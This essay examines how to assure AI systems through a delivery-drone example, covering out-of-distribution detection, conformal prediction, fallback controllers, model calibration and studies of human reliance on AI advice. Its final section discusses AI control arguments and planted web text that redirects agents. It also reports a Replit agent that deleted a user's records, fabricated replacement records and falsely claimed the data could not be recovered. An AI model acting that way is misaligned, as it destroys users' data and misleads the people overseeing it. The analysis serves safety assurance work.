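In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthened one of these impossibility results and disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues, but also found more cases in which detection can be learned. In one, a known minimum distance separates all familiar inputs from all unfamiliar ones, so the detector can accept anything within that distance of a training example. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and with enough examples it will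 rarely reject a familiar one.

The developer may need a very large number of pictures. If familiar gardens vary along 20 dimensions and the examples have to cover every combination of ten levels of each, the developer needs 10²⁰ pictures. The developer also has to know that the minimum distance exists. A detector therefore has its own operating envelope, and the official should ask which kinds of unfamiliar garden it covers.

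### Miss rates and false alarms

Recent tests show how much results depend on the kind of unfamiliar input. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) started from ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of pictures in 1,000 categories. Annotators identified 655 pictures that belong to none of the categories, such as one of a fish called a Denison barb that had been labelled an electric ray. These pictures cover 522 kinds of object.

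The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it accepted 95 per cent of the correctly included pictures and raised false alarms on the other 5 per cent. They then counted how many of the 655 outsiders it missed.

| Detector | Outsiders missed |
|---|---|
| Best classifier of eight, with the best of 21 scoring methods | 64.4% |
| Worst classifier of the eight, with its best scoring method | 80.2% |
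| Best model that matches pictures to words, given a list of likely outside labels | about 51% |
| The same model, given the correct outside labels | 6.0% |

A language model generated the list of likely labels by naming 20 close relatives of each category. The much better result with the correct labels suggests that the model being tested could distinguish the objects but lacked the right names to compare them with. Nobody can supply the names of unforeseen objects in advance.

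These pictures are unusually hard because each had already fooled the people who built ImageNet-1k. On 11 older test sets, the most accurate classifier missed between 1.2 and 48.2 per cent of outsiders, compared with 65 per cent here. A drone would probably recognise a snowfield as outside its limits but often miss a scarecrow. Even at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, a fleet making 10,000 deliveries each day would turn back from 500 ordinary gardens.

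Stricter settings produce more false positives. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which tested detectors on a collection of 3.1 million images, also set thresholds for a true-positive rate of 99 per cent. Most methods then had false-positive rates above 30 per cent, even on outside images that should have been easy to detect.

A drone also has to detect problems quickly. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors on a simulated spacecraft landing under the control of a trained network. They introduced nine kinds of fault, including noisy sensors, a stuck engine and gradual drift, and ran the simulation for 334 steps after each fault began.

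The detector that best separated faulty moments from normal ones predicted the craft's next state and measured the error in its prediction. It took 272 steps on average to raise an alarm, counting runs without an alarm as 334. The quickest detector, which looked for changes in recent patterns of motion, took 49. The first detector was slow largely because its threshold was the highest score it had given to a reserved sample of normal data. This threshold avoids false alarms, but many faults did not push the score above it until late in the run. When a fault changed the effect of the main engine, the detector raised no alarm in any of the 20 runs.

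Lowering the threshold would help, but it would also cause more false alarms. To catch 95 per cent of faulty moments, each of these two detectors would have flagged about 38 per cent of normal ones, averaged over the nine faults. The results come from one simulated craft with one trained network, so the figures may not apply to a real drone. A real drone would still need the alarm in time, because one that takes 20 seconds to land gets no benefit from an alarm after 25, however accurate it is.

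### How far an output may be wrong

Conformal prediction concerns the output instead of the input. It adds a margin of error to each prediction, using cases that the developer kept out of training. Suppose the drone's software estimates the distance to the nearest person. The standard recipe, which *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) sets out, would run as follows:

1. Collect n held-out cases in which somebody has measured the true distance.
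2. Calculate the software's error in each case, and rank the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate a, and take the error at position (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up.
4. Use that error as the margin around every new estimate.

With n = 999 and a = 0.05, the position is 1,000 × 0.95 = 950. If the 950th error is 1.4 metres, the software reports each distance as its estimate plus or minus 1.4 metres. To keep five metres from people, the drone should land only if the estimate is at least 6.4 metres.

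*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) restates the proof. If the new case comes from the same source as the held-out cases, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls in the first 950 is therefore at least 95 per cent. The proof does not depend on how the network works or how its errors are distributed, so it applies to a black box.

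The guarantee is an average over the random choice of both the held-out cases and the new case. Once the developer has collected 999 held-out cases, the true coverage is fixed but unknown. The distribution given in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) implies that the coverage will usually lie between about 93.6 and 96.3 per cent.

Showing that errors are rare takes as much data here as in ordinary testing. With ten held-out cases and a = 0.05, the formula sets the margin at the 11th error, but there are only ten, so the margin has to be infinite. A finite margin that fails at most once in 100,000 cases requires at least 99,999 held-out cases with a measured distance.

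#### An average can hide a bad group

Suppose nine tenths of gardens have no washing line, and the margin covers the true distance in 99 per cent of those gardens and 59 per cent of the rest. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.95, as promised, but in gardens with washing lines the margin fails about two times in five. As with the trial landings, the overall figure also stops applying if the mix of gardens changes.

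The developer can protect a known group, here gardens with washing lines, by calculating a separate margin from held-out gardens in that group. Nobody can do this for every possible garden. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that, without assumptions about the data, a method can guarantee coverage for each individual input only by giving the useless answer that anything is possible. For data that drift over time, *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) gives a weaker guarantee by subtracting a penalty from the coverage, and somebody then has to show that the penalty is small.

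The guarantee covers all of the software's estimates, but the drone lands only where the software reports plenty of room. If the software's worst errors are overestimates of how far away people are, those errors will be more common among the gardens where the drone lands than among gardens in general. The official should therefore ask for the error rate among cases where the drone would have landed.

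### A simple controller in reserve

An alarm is useful only if it leads to a safe response. In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed Simplex, an arrangement in which a complex controller normally runs the system and a simple, verified one stands by. A decision module monitors the system's state and switches control to the simple controller before the complex one can cause harm. Sha later gave the example of the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated flight controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747.

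Engineers do not have to verify the complex controller at all, which makes the design attractive for neural networks. They have to prove some things about everything else:

- From every state in some set R, the simple controller keeps the system safe indefinitely.
- The decision module always switches while the state is still in R, whatever the complex controller does before the switch takes effect.
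- The sensors that measure the state are accurate to within a known error.
- No single fault can disable the complex controller and the simple one together.

The timing of the switch is easy to get wrong. A drone flying towards a greenhouse at six metres per second, with a simple controller that brakes at four metres per second squared, needs 6²/(2 × 4) = 4.5 metres to stop. But the decision module might check the distance only every 0.1 seconds, and the switch might take another 0.2 seconds. In those 0.3 seconds, a faulty network could accelerate the drone at four metres per second squared. The drone would travel about 2 metres and reach 7.2 metres per second, then need about 6.5 metres to stop. The module therefore has to start the switch as soon as it detects that the distance is below about 8.5 metres, nearly twice the simple braking distance.

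This kind of runtime assurance has a good record where the danger is easy to measure. The US Air Force's F-16s have a system that takes over from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and the Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. The aircraft's height and the shape of the terrain are enough to determine when the system should act.

Protecting people in gardens is harder because a rangefinder can measure the distance to a greenhouse but cannot distinguish a person from a post. If the decision module uses the same network as the complex controller to recognise people, both will miss the man in the pale shirt. A separate heat sensor would help, though it would also miss some people. The module could instead treat every upright object as a person, but the drone would then return with many more parcels undelivered.

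### When there is no safe fallback

Simplex also assumes that R contains the states the system will be in. A drone that meets an obstacle with a full battery can climb and fly home. With 3 per cent left, it can do neither for long and may have no clear place to land. To prevent this, the monitor has to refuse the delivery much earlier, while the drone still has enough charge to return.

Some tasks have stages with no safe way to stop. An aircraft that is too fast to stop on the runway has to take off. A surgical robot cannot let go of a blood vessel halfway through a cut, and a car that stops in a motorway tunnel may cause a crash. A fallback that is safe for one vehicle can also be dangerous when a whole fleet uses it at once. If a rising wind sends 200 drones to the same emergency landing site, the site may be safe for only the first ten.

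A fallback can do harm when the system misjudges what has happened. In October 2023 a driverless taxi operated by Cruise hit a woman in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. The taxi stopped, but its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The taxi then pulled over to the kerb, as it was designed to do after such a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally a sensible fallback, but it was safe only if nobody was under the car, and the software had no reliable way to check this.

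### Systems that assess their own competence

Monitors can also track the condition of the machine itself. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018), Fisher, Collins and colleagues proposed that a system should continually check whether it remains within the bounds under which a regulator certified it. They call this self-certification, though the system cannot issue itself a new certificate.

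The design relies on two models in particular. The self model describes the machine's components and how each should behave, for instance that a sensor should send 20 readings a second. If the rate drops to 10, the system can flag the sensor as faulty and stop relying on it. A sensor that sends incorrect readings at the expected rate is harder to detect. The safety model describes the certified bounds, which engineers extract from the safety case.

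In one example, a drone has to report its status to the ground at least once a second, and its antenna counts as working only if it can both send and receive. When the antenna is damaged, a monitor warns the software agent in charge that the drone can no longer send its reports. This warning may be wrong, because the antenna may have lost only the ability to receive. The agent therefore checks whether the antenna can still send, or whether other equipment can do the job. In the worst case, the agent makes an emergency landing.

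Monitors like this are often easier to verify than the whole system because they are simpler. But Fisher and colleagues expected to write the first ones by hand, since safety cases are long, informal documents. They left building and deploying such systems to future work. A monitor also misses any hazard that its safety case omits, so if nobody considered wet patios, it won't check for them.

In 2019 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started a programme called Competency-Aware Machine Learning to develop machine-learning systems that could assess how well they would do a task in given conditions and tell people in terms they understood. In an example from BAE Systems, a contractor, a vehicle reports that it has avoided obstacles 1,000 times in dry, sunny conditions with over 99 per cent accuracy, but only 100 times in rain, with 80 per cent accuracy, and recommends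 that a person take over.

Such a report is useful because it gives the number of attempts as well as the success rate. Eighty successes in 100 attempts are compatible with a true rate of about 71 to 87 per cent. The report's usefulness still depends on how its categories are defined, since "rain" could cover both drizzle and a cloudburst.

### Whether language models know when they are wrong

A language model can state its confidence in words, but somebody has to check whether that confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence, for example, are right 80 per cent of the time. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a model that is right 70 per cent of the time and always states 70 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the mistakes.

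Language models have some of this ability. In 2022 Anthropic researchers led by Saurav Kadavath found that large models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions when the questions were suitably formatted. Models could also be trained to predict whether they would know an answer, but these predictions were less well calibrated on new kinds of task, where an official would most need them. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated after its basic training but less so after the further training that made it an assistant.

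Part of the problem may be how developers score models. In 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argued that most tests reward guessing because they give no credit for "I don't know". On one set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini declined to answer 1 per cent of the time and was wrong 75 per cent of the time, while the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52 per cent of the time and was wrong 26 per cent of the time. But o4-mini got slightly more answers right (24 per cent, against 22), so a ranking by correct answers would put it ahead of the more cautious model.

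Longer tasks seem harder to judge than single questions. In December 2025 Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut reported that every model they tested overestimated its chance of success, though most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would complete. On tasks with several steps, some leading models became more overconfident as they went on. If the model in charge of the drone's deliveries reports 95 per cent confidence, the official should bear in mind that nobody has yet checked such figures against the results of deliveries to gardens.

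### Competence and explanation

A statement of competence predicts how well a system will do, while an explanation gives the causes of what it did. A system can predict that it will land safely in 98 per cent of gardens like this one without identifying why the other 2 per cent of landings go wrong. An explanation such as "I landed because the shape was still and cold" leaves out how often still, cold shapes turn out to be people.

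An explanation and a statement of competence also need different evidence. To check an explanation, engineers have to alter the supposed causes and see whether the decision changes. They can check a statement of competence against a record of results without knowing how the system works inside, which makes it easier to test unless failures are too rare to count. A statement of competence is a form of operating envelope that the system applies to the current case, so a condition such as "gardens like this one" needs as exact a definition as any other.

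A warning that the drone is only 60 per cent confident may be more useful to the dispatcher than the drone's reasons, though whether such numbers improve people's decisions is a separate question. The developer needs the reasons, because a confidence of 60 per cent is not enough to decide whether to clean the lens or retrain the network.

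## Whether explanations or stated limits improve people's reliance

When the drone's software cannot decide whether a shape is a person, it could send the picture to the dispatcher with a recommendation to land or turn back. The developer could also show him the software's reasons, its confidence, or a list of the conditions in which it tends to fail. Researchers have tested all three on several thousand people. Explanations have mostly made people accept more advice without making them better at rejecting bad advice. Information about a system's limits has worked somewhat better, but there is less evidence for this.

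### Why more trust may not help

Trust calibration means matching people's reliance on a system to how reliable it is in each case. The dispatcher's reliance is well calibrated if he accepts the software's recommendation when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong. A simple measure is how much more often he accepts right recommendations than wrong ones. If he accepts both equally often, he can't tell them apart, however much he trusts the software.

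Suppose he handles 100 doubtful landings, and the software is right about 80 of them and wrong about 20.

| The dispatcher | Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | Gap between the two rates | Good decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 64 (80%) | 10 (50%) | 30 points | 74 |
| Trusts more, calibration unchanged | 72 (90%) | 12 (60%) | 30 points | 80 |
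| Trusts more, calibration worse | 72 (90%) | 18 (90%) | None | 74 |
| Trusts no more than at first, calibration better | 72 (90%) | 2 (10%) | 80 points | 90 |
| Accepts everything | 80 (100%) | 20 (100%) | None | 80 |

More trust can raise the number of good decisions simply because the software is usually right. A dispatcher who accepts everything makes more good decisions than he did at first, although he no longer checks anything. The number of good decisions also treats all mistakes as equal. If all 20 wrong recommendations are to land where somebody is standing, accepting 18 of them is far worse than accepting ten, even though the total is 74 in both cases.

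People show automation bias when they follow automated advice that is wrong. They can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, and stop trusting a system after seeing it fail. A developer who measures only how much dispatchers trust the drone would count automation bias as a success.

### Explanations and bad advice

Many early experiments found that people made better decisions when software explained its advice. But the software was usually much more accurate than the people, so anything that persuaded them to accept more of its advice would have improved their results. In one experiment, people identified fake hotel reviews 51 per cent of the time on their own and 75 per cent of the time with the software's help, while the software alone identified them 87 per cent of the time.

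In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and software were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, who do small paid jobs online. Some judged whether each of 50 reviews of beers or books was positive, with help from software that was right 84 per cent of the time. Others answered 20 logic questions from a law school entrance test, with help from software that was right 65 per cent of the time. One group saw each recommendation with the software's confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions. About 100 people completed each version.

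Adding explanations to the software's recommendation and confidence did not significantly improve people's accuracy in any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews, people were right 82 per cent of the time alone, 89 per cent when they saw the recommendation and confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw an explanation. For the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer helped people when the software was right and misled them when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. The book reviews did not follow this pattern, perhaps because most people could see the software's mistakes themselves.

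Bansal and colleagues also tried giving the case for both answers when the software was unsure. People agreed less often with the recommendations it was unsure about, but their final answers were not significantly better. Doubting the software helped only if they then solved the problem themselves. Participants still liked good explanations. Among those judging beer reviews, 70 per cent of people who saw explanations written by a person found the software's help useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence.

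The highlighted words came from LIME, which only approximates how a model works, so the quality of the explanations might be to blame. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by showing some people the entire model, a simple formula for the price of a flat in New York that added, for instance, $350,000 for each bathroom. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated prices with the model's help. Some saw the formula and others saw only its results. The formula used either two facts about the flat or eight, but everyone saw the same flats, and the two versions predicted the same price for nearly all of them.

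People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary flats, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the results of the eight-fact formula. The model was more accurate than they were, so they would have done better to follow it exactly.

The researchers also invented a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model badly overvalued. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices and got the same result.

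Too much information was probably the cause. When the researchers added a note saying that the flat was unusual, the difference between the groups almost disappeared. The note was more like a runtime monitor's warning of an unfamiliar input than an explanation. For the dispatcher, a warning that the picture contains a trampoline, and that the software's training data had none, might be more useful than a complete account of how the software weighs shapes and heat.

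### Deciding before seeing the advice

People may ignore the content of an explanation because checking it takes effort. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways of making people think before accepting an AI system's advice. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI system gave them advice, which was wrong for one meal in four because the system failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates.

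Some participants got the advice and an explanation straight away. Others first had to click a button, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer. The table shows how well participants identified the ingredient to remove.

| | No advice | Advice and explanation straight away | Advice and explanation after a click, a wait or an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
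| Right answer when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the wrong advice | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

This is a clear case of automation bias. People who could have found the right ingredient about half the time on their own almost never found it when the software recommended a different one. Making people think first helped, but they still did worse on those meals than people who got no advice. Their overall results were almost the same as those of people who got advice without having to think first, so they must have gained slightly less from good advice.

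Every group that received advice also received an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations contributed to the problem, but they did not prevent it. People who said they trusted or liked the system more also did worse when it was wrong. Thinking first mainly helped people who enjoy mental effort. When the advice was wrong, the share of them who got both the ingredient and its replacement right rose from 2 to 11 per cent. Among the others it rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could easily be chance.

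A dispatcher could give his own answer before seeing the software's, but he would have to do this for every doubtful picture, and the drone would have to hover while he thought.

### Learning where a system fails

To override the software at the right moments, the dispatcher needs a fairly accurate idea of where it fails. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied whether people can learn this from experience. In each version of the experiment, 25 crowd workers watched objects pass along a simulated assembly line while an AI system called Marvin reported which ones were defective. Workers earned four cents for accepting a correct report, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and could always choose a reliable check that paid nothing. Accepting therefore made money on average only if Marvin was right more than 80 per cent of the time.

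When Marvin failed on one simple kind of object, such as small circles, workers gradually learned to override it. One worker first thought Marvin failed only on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and eventually realised that colour didn't matter. Teams did worse when the failures followed a more complicated rule, such as "red squares or small circles", and they generally did worse when the objects had more visible features.

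Workers found erratic failures much harder to learn. They still improved when Marvin failed on only 70 or 85 per cent of the objects in the problem group, as long as it was always right about the rest. But when it failed on 85 per cent of the problem group and 15 per cent of the other objects, the share of workers making the best choice stayed close to half.

The payments may partly explain this last result. When Marvin was always right outside the problem group, accepting a report there earned four cents. When it was wrong 15 per cent of the time, accepting one earned an average of only one cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so workers lost little by not accepting it. The researchers excluded the worst-performing quarter of the workers to remove careless answers, so the results may overstate how well a typical person would do.

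A dispatcher could probably learn that the drone misses people on wet paving, but would struggle to learn that it sometimes misses kneeling people in pale clothes when the sun is low. Neural networks often fail in the second way, under a specific combination of conditions. There is little evidence about which error patterns people can learn in realistic work. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few earlier studies had compared different patterns.

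#### Teaching people the pattern

A developer can tell dispatchers where a system fails instead of leaving them to find out for themselves. In earlier work by Hussein Mozannar and two co-authors, only half of the participants correctly described the groups of cases where a system was weak or strong, and those who did performed better. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) automated the description of such groups. Software found groups of cases in which people relied on an AI system too much or too little, and a language model described each group in words. Participants then learned the resulting rules in a short lesson with examples.

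In one task, people looked for traffic lights in blurred pictures of roads, with 50 participants in each group. In the other, people answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, which explained each answer in a sentence. Some participants saw reminders of the rules during the task, with or without the lesson.

| Share of right answers | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
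| Software alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with software, no lesson | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| After the lesson | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Reminders, no lesson | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Lesson and reminders | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lesson raised accuracy on the traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points, and people also decided faster. The groups were small, so the true gain could be from about two to nine points. Everyone had already seen a card describing the software's accuracy on different kinds of picture, so this gain was in addition to any benefit from the card.

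It made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues think this was because GPT-3.5 was far better than the participants, and because its explanations often included statements of uncertainty. People can also learn something about the system's limits from such explanations.

The reminders did not reliably help in either task and may have done harm on the exam questions. A correct list of limits on the dispatcher's screen might therefore be useless unless someone has trained him with it.

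### Stated confidence compared with explanations

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) compared the two kinds of help in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. Participants used census data to predict whether each of 40 people earned more than $50,000 a year. They answered first, then saw the software's answer and could switch to it. The software was right in 75 per cent of these cases and the participants in about 65 per cent.

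The first experiment divided 72 participants among eight versions. In half of them, the software showed how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. Participants who saw these figures relied on the software much more when its confidence was above 80 per cent, while those who didn't see them relied on it about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. The figures improved calibration even when participants had to hand over the decision without seeing the software's answer.

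However, the participants' final answers were no more accurate. They did even worse than the software on the cases that were hard for it, so knowing that it might be wrong did not help them find the right answer.

In the second experiment, another nine people saw a bar chart of how much each fact had contributed to the prediction, calculated with Shapley values. Much like people who had no extra information, they switched to the software's answer about equally often at all levels of confidence. The group was too small to show that explanations have no effect, but they switched significantly less often than people who saw the confidence figures, which is some evidence that the figures had more influence in this task.

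If dusk hides a shape from the camera, the dispatcher probably won't recognise it on his screen either. But unlike these participants, he doesn't have to guess what it is, because he can always send the drone home. Accurate confidence figures could therefore prevent injuries even if they never helped him identify anyone.

### Pooled results

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared different tasks using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results.

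Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Neither explanations nor displays of confidence made a significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to these two features and more to how people and AI divide the work.

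Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One group of researchers found both effects using the same set-up for two tasks. In recognising birds, people alone scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 and the combination 90. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 and the combination 69. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong.

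The finding about explanations is weaker than it may appear. It comes from comparing experiments that differed in many other ways. Their results also varied enormously, and explanations that help in some tasks and harm in others could average out to no effect. The analysis doesn't contradict Zhang's finding that confidence figures improve calibration, because it measured performance, which didn't improve in Zhang's study either.

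#### Language models

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

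This time, people gained more over working alone when the AI gave explanations. A language model's explanations may simply be more helpful than highlighted words. But gains over people alone were also larger when the AI was better than the person, and anything that makes people accept more advice will improve their results when the AI is better. Vaccaro and colleagues report no matching gain over the person or the AI, whichever did better alone, and warn that these comparisons do not establish causation. AI agents also did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

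The older pattern in performance therefore holds for generative AI. It may also hold for explanations, but the analysis cannot show whether it does because it did not measure how often people accepted wrong answers.

A language model's explanations may help people most when they also show how likely the answer is to be wrong. GPT-3.5's admissions of doubt may have done this for the exam questions, but everyone in that experiment who saw its answers also saw its explanations, so Mozannar and colleagues could not measure how much the admissions helped.

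### Short tasks, low stakes and amateurs

Most of these experiments differ greatly from a dispatcher's job. The people judging reviews spent an average of 13 minutes on the task, and those predicting incomes lost two cents for a wrong answer. A dispatcher who might injure a child has much more reason to be careful, and after a year he may know well how the drone behaves. Wood similarly argues that soldiers learn more from long training with one machine than from its explanations.

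People could also be worse at catching errors in real work. The software in these experiments was wrong about 15 to 35 per cent of the time, so participants had plenty of practice at catching its mistakes. A dispatcher might see thousands of correct recommendations before a wrong one, which might come at the end of a night shift.

Using professionals may not remove the problem. Buçinca and colleagues point out that experts also rely on mental shortcuts, which sometimes cause errors. They cite evidence that doctors who misdiagnose a patient very often have the necessary knowledge but are biased or combine the information badly.

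Studies of crowd workers may still understate the benefits of AI. Crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did in the 2026 analysis, though the 2024 analysis found no significant difference between types of participant. A safety case for the drone should not use the exact percentages from any of these experiments. The general finding, that people shown an explanation still accept bad advice, is much better supported.

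### The dispatcher and the official

Nearly all of this evidence concerns operators, who decide case by case whether to rely on a system. The official decides once, over several months, whether the evidence justifies letting the fleet fly, and she can ask engineers to check what she reads. In Tate's terms, the experiments are about whether people trust a system appropriately, and she has to decide whether it is assured. The fact that explanations didn't help crowd workers with beer reviews is therefore no reason to leave explanations out of her safety case.

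Two findings come closer to the situation of the official, who wants to predict what a system will do in cases nobody has tried. People who saw the short price formula were better at predicting the model's output for new flats, but people who saw all eight parts of the longer formula were the worst. Bansal and colleagues also cite research in which explanations led data scientists to trust models too much when deciding whether to deploy them, so expertise and time may not fully protect the official.

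She does need evidence about operators if the safety case relies on them. Suppose the software recommends landing on somebody once in 10,000 landings, and she will accept no more than one such landing in 100,000. The dispatchers must reject at least nine in ten of those recommendations. The developer could test this by planting wrong recommendations in the dispatchers' ordinary work. If they caught 95 out of 100, their true detection rate would probably lie between about 89 and 98 per cent, so the test would not quite show that they catch nine in ten. The dispatchers would also have to be unaware of which cases were planted, or they might be more alert than usual.

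A software update could undo such a result. Bansal and colleagues found that a more accurate version of a system can make a team perform worse if it fails in places where people have learned to trust it. If a new version of the drone's software detects people better at dusk but starts to miss those beside hedges, the dispatchers will keep worrying about dusk until somebody retrains them.

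## Whether either basis works for general-purpose AI agents

The drone has one job, so the official could at least begin to list the conditions in which it works. Now suppose that its developer maintains the fleet's software with a general-purpose agent, a language model that pursues a goal over many steps using tools. This agent reads fault reports, searches the web for documentation, writes new code for the drones and releases it. The official could restrict the drone to calm weather by setting a wind limit, but there is no comparable condition to which the agent could be restricted.

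### Conditions that nobody can list

In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) writes that safety engineers normally begin by drawing a system boundary around the parts of the world that count as the system, usually those the designer controls. A boundary that is too tight leaves some risks out of the safety argument, while one that is too wide makes the designer answer for risks that nobody on the project can control. The engineers then state the operational design domain, and they usually consider harm from intended use but not from deliberate attacks.

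The fleet agent makes each of these steps difficult. Suppose it writes a script that keeps running after the agent has stopped. If the boundary encloses only the model and its instructions, the argument leaves out the script's risks. If the boundary encloses everything the agent might write, it includes programs that do not exist yet. A web page the agent consults may contain text planted to redirect it, so an attack can happen during intended use. A domain such as "software maintenance" covers both correcting a spelling mistake and rewriting the rule for when to land.

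Long, a doctoral student among the University of York's safety assurance researchers, concludes that it isn't clear how to apply safety engineering methods to advanced AI, or whether they would work. He thinks anyone who tries will run into the unsolved problems of agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they reason. An engineer might reply that she doesn't need a theory of agency if she can restrict the agent tightly enough.

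Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* by comparing AI with aircraft and nuclear plants. Engineers design aircraft and nuclear plants to a specification, while AI developers discover what a model can do after training it. Many AI tasks also have no agreed right answer, so developers argue that the system does no worse than what it replaces. An outside supplier may also update the model without the knowledge of the organisation that uses it.

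A comparison between an agent and its predecessor should account for how often each one acts. If human programmers introduce a dangerous fault in one release out of 1,000, an agent with the same rate is no worse per release. But if it releases code ten times as often, the fleet will get ten times as many dangerous faults. Lee and colleagues still support safety cases, and propose reusable templates with links to live measurements so that developers can revise a case as the system changes.

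Errors may also become less regular as the work gets harder. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, discusses a study where Anthropic researchers gave models the same problem many times. On harder tasks, the models' mistakes varied more from one attempt to the next. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Kinne accepts the measurements but not that conclusion, because the method works only on tasks with known answers, and much of what agents do has no known answer.

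Scattered failures require more testing in either case. If the agent always mishandles a certain kind of update, one test of that update will reveal the fault. If it mishandles the update one time in 50, one successful test is very little evidence of reliability. By the 3/n rule, testers would need about 150 runs of the same task without a failure to rule out a failure rate that high.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

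The developer can avoid listing conditions by restricting the agent so that some property holds whatever it decides, as the governor did for the drone's descent speed. If the agent can read only a copy of the customer database, it cannot delete the original, and the developer can know this without predicting its reasoning. In this envelope, the permissions are the conditions, and the claim about behaviour is that the original database will survive.

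Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call this a control argument. They compare it to arguing that a robber will not steal a diamond because he is in jail. Engineers assume that the agent will follow its best strategy for causing a catastrophe, and a red team playing the attacker tries to find that strategy and show that it fails. The argument also requires the developer to keep the model's weights secure, since a thief could run a copy without any restrictions.

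Written instructions are a much weaker limit. The software engineer Marc Brooker (2026) accepts that careful prompting makes agents more successful, but considers it insufficient for safety because people want agents precisely for their ability to find ways round unexpected difficulties. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI governance* likewise distinguishes between forbidding an action in a prompt and making it technically impossible.

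Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, describes how an investor used an agent from Replit to build software on a database of contacts. The investor wrote his main restrictions in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 executives' records, made up 4,000 user records, and wrongly told him that he could not recover the lost data. Denying the agent's account permission to delete would have protected the records, however the agent interpreted his restrictions.

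Huang argues that permissions apply at the wrong level. A person authorises a task, the software checks single operations, and the harm appears in the outcome. Forty-seven approved operations can together produce an outcome that nobody would have approved. For example, the fleet agent might have permission to read customers' addresses and to send emails, which are each reasonable unless it uses them together.

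An agent that takes ten steps, each chosen from 20 permitted operations, has about ten trillion possible sequences, too many for anyone to check. The official should instead look for a rule that covers them all, such as one that prevents any process with access to addresses from connecting to the outside world. Engineers can enforce such a rule without understanding the agent, but it will also stop the agent from telling a customer that her parcel is late.

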